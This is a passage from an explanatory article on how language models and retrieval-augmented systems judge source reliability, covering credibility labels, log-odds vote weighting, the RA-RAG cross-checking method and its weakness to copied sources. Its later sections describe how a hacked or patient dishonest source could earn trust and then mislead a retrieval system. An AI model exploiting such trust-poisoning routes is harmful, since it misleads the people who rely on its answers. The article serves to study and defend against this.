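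They also put web addresses in front of questions after training. On commonsense questions without worked examples, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site. The improvement may reflect trust in Fact Monster, or it may arise because trivia sites contain text that resembles quiz questions and their answers. A made-up address, factquizmaster.com, gave a similar improvement. It has no track record, so the model must have responded to the words in the address, and anyone can register an address with suitable words.

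These models were small and had not gone through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *The SMeL Test* describes such models as small proofs of concept, but predicts that more capable ones trained with source information could learn to judge sources.

### Labels and votes in retrieval

A retrieval system records the source of each document, so it can use reliability scores without retraining the model. In *credibility-aware generation*, a method by Pan and colleagues (2024), the system labels each document as high or low credibility based on its source's reputation, and includes the label in the prompt. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) object in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* that many sources have no clear reputation, and that a good reputation doesn't guarantee accuracy. Two labels are also too coarse to separate a source that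 is right 80% of the time from one that is right 99%.

The method depends on the model using the label properly, but the small models that Guo and colleagues tested made little use of a source's stated accuracy.

A system can avoid this problem by combining the sources' answers itself. On a yes-or-no question, it should weight each source's vote by how much the report should shift the log-odds, which is ln(r/(1 − r)) for a source that is right a fraction r of the time. Suppose a newspaper that is right 90% of the time says that the ferry runs on Sundays, and several websites that are each right 60% of the time say that it doesn't. The newspaper's vote counts for 2.20 and each website's for 0.41. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the system should favor the one with the larger total.

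| Websites that disagree with the newspaper | Their total weight | Probability that the newspaper is right |
|---|---|---|
| Five, independent | 2.03 | 54% |
| Six, independent | 2.43 | 44% |
| Six, of which five copied the other | 0.41 | 86% |

Suppose a newspaper's claim outweighs the opposing claims of five independent websites, but not six. If five of the six websites copied the other one, the newspaper is very likely right. A system that doesn't detect the copying will count six votes and choose the websites' answer.

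A source's weight also depends on the number of possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, all the websites that are wrong give the same answer. If there are m possible answers and mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the weight becomes ln((m − 1)r/(1 − r)). With six possible answers, the newspaper's weight is 3.81 and each website's is 2.01, so two independent websites that agree outweigh it. Their agreement is stronger evidence here because they would rarely make the same mistake by chance. Copied mistakes are therefore even more misleading on questions with many possible answers.

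### Estimating reliability by cross-checking

The vote needs a value of r for every source. Hwang and colleagues estimate it without an answer key, by checking the sources against each other on a set of test questions. Their system, RA-RAG, works as follows:

1. It searches each source separately and has a language model answer from that source's documents alone. If the answer doesn't fit the documents, the system replaces it with "I don't know".
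2. It groups answers that mean the same thing and takes a vote, in which every source starts with a weight of 1.
3. It gives each source a score, w, which is the share of its answers that agreed with the winning answers. Replies of "I don't know" don't count.
4. It changes each source's weight to Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeats the vote and the scoring until the weights settle.

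In one example, six sources were asked when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would start. Two answered November 2018, one answered November 2017, and three didn't know. The system had scored the two sources that answered 2018 at 0.26 and 0.32, and the one that answered 2017 at 0.89, which gave them weights of 0.56, 0.92 and 4.34. It therefore correctly chose 2017, whereas a simple vote would have picked 2018.

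The weights rise linearly with the score, unlike log-odds. On a yes-or-no question with six sources, a source that is right 90% of the time would get a weight of 4.4, and one that is right 60% of the time would get 2.6. Two weak sources could then outvote the strong one, when it should take six. On an open question with six possible answers, two weak sources should be enough, so the simpler formula works well there. Hwang and colleagues note that N can be set lower than the number of sources. Even with N at 2, five weak sources would outvote the strong one on the yes-or-no question, when it should still take six.

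Most tests of RA-RAG used artificial sources that gave true or false documents at chosen rates. RA-RAG was more accurate than a simple vote and than ordinary retrieval, and nearly as accurate as a version given the true rates. With 1,000 sources, GPT-4o mini answered 78.0% of questions correctly when the system consulted all of them, and 76.8% when it consulted only the four most reliable ones that had something relevant. Using only four sources cut the number of model calls from 1,000 to about nine. Picking the four most reliable sources regardless of relevance lowered accuracy to 68.9%, because a reliable source may have nothing on the subject.

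In a harder test, some of nine sources were right 10% of the time and the rest 90%. A simple vote did much worse once more than four were bad, while RA-RAG still did well. This is surprising because RA-RAG begins by giving every source an equal vote. The bad sources probably didn't always give the same wrong answer, which would let a minority of good sources win the vote.

This advantage disappears when sources copy each other. Suppose a website is right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and two other sites copy everything it publishes. Two independent newspapers are each right 90% of the time. In the first round, the three sites always form the majority, so each scores 100%. Each newspaper scores 58%, because it agrees with the sites only when both are right or both are wrong. These scores give the sites an even larger majority in the next round. Training the model to ignore repetition,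 as Schuster and colleagues did, would not help, because the system counts the votes outside the model. The system would need to identify which sites share their information.

### Who supplies the scores

Cross-checking works best where many sources cover the same claims. Hwang and colleagues also tried it on claims by two politicians and a breaking-news account on the social network X, which they checked using Google News.

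| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Share of claims rated true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| Account on X | 244 | 66.0% | 73.8% |

The estimates were close, but they were less accurate for the account on X, whose recent claims had less coverage. The researchers expect more difficulty with specialised topics, where few sources can confirm a claim.

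The politicians' ratings came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which, according to Bashlovkina and colleagues, picks statements that would make a typical person wonder if they are true. A politician who is right about most things may therefore have a poor record on the statements PolitiFact checks. The 16.5% for Politician A covers only the statements PolitiFact checked, so a system that applied it to everything the politician said would give the source far too little weight.

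Fact-checkers have never assessed most websites. *TRACE* (2025) describes a small model trained to score reliability from an article's text, on a scale from 0.1 to 1. Its developers kept all the articles from some sources out of training to test whether the model could judge sources it had not seen. Such a score can cover new websites, but their owners control the text it is based on. The model's instructions tell it to consider whether an article uses transparent methods such as statistical data, and Pradhan and Goley's experiments showed that even impossible statistics can make a source more persuasive.

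The model that answers the question could also score the sources. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* found a correlation of 0.41 between models' ratings of sources and existing ratings, and describes the models' ratings as moderately accurate. A test in *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such ratings may add little. The method splits an answer into claims and checks each one against every retrieved document. If some documents support a claim and others contradict it, the system passes this information to the model, which then answers again.

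On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-20b from 82.60% to 85.03%. When the model also rated the documents' trustworthiness before answering again, accuracy rose to 85.19%. The extra 0.16 points amount to about one question in a test of nearly 800. Liu and colleagues call the test preliminary and the gain modest. They still conclude that reliability and awareness of conflict complement each other, but a difference of one question is too small to support that conclusion.

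In one of their failures, a model was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore and first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are. After learning that its documents disagreed, it switched to the wrong answer because several apparently authoritative pages said that chewing gum was illegal. Better scores would have to correct this kind of error. If those pages repeated a common misconception, they were not independent evidence, and a model that shared the misconception might well have rated them as trustworthy.

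An error in a source's score also does more damage than an error in one document, because it affects every question on which the system uses the source. Errors near the top of the scale matter most. If a system believes a source is right 99% of the time when the true figure is 90%, it gives the source a weight of 4.60 instead of 2.20. On a yes-or-no question, outvoting that source would then take twelve independent sources with 60% accuracy instead of six.

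### Sources that earn trust and then mislead

A source with a good record can become unreliable. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a reliable account that hackers take over. RA-RAG calculates its scores in advance, so it would keep treating the account as reliable until the next update. A dishonest owner could also build up a good record on purpose, by publishing accurate timetables and weather reports for years, and then lie about something important.

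Suppose a website has been right in 95 of 100 reports, which gives it a weight of 2.94. If it now publishes a false claim, the site will outweigh two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time, whose weights add up to 2.77. After ten false reports in a row, its record is still 95 out of 110, with a weight of 1.85. A system that counted only the last 20 reports might count ten of them as false and reduce the weight to zero. But with only 20 reports, a source that is right 80% of the time could easily score 70% or 90% by luck. Separate scores for each topic would make it harder to build trust with easy reports, but each score would be based on even fewer reports.

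Trust that a model acquires in training raises the same problem. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often each tag accompanied correct definitions. When one tag's definitions were correct 95% of the time and the other's 5% of the time, the model relied more on the first tag's false definitions than on the second tag's true ones, even though its training text included questions and answers that contradicted the false definitions. The researchers warn that a model could come to trust a large body of conspiracy theories that support each other in a similar way.

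Training a model on labels that are always right may also carry a risk, because the model has no reason to learn to check them. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on 8,000 commonsense questions with perfectly reliable annotations, and warns that such information can silently control a model's behaviour.

If a retrieval system gives a hacked newspaper a high trust score, its developer can lower the score, and the next answer will reflect the change. The developer of a model that stores this trust in its parameters has to discover it first and then retrain the model.
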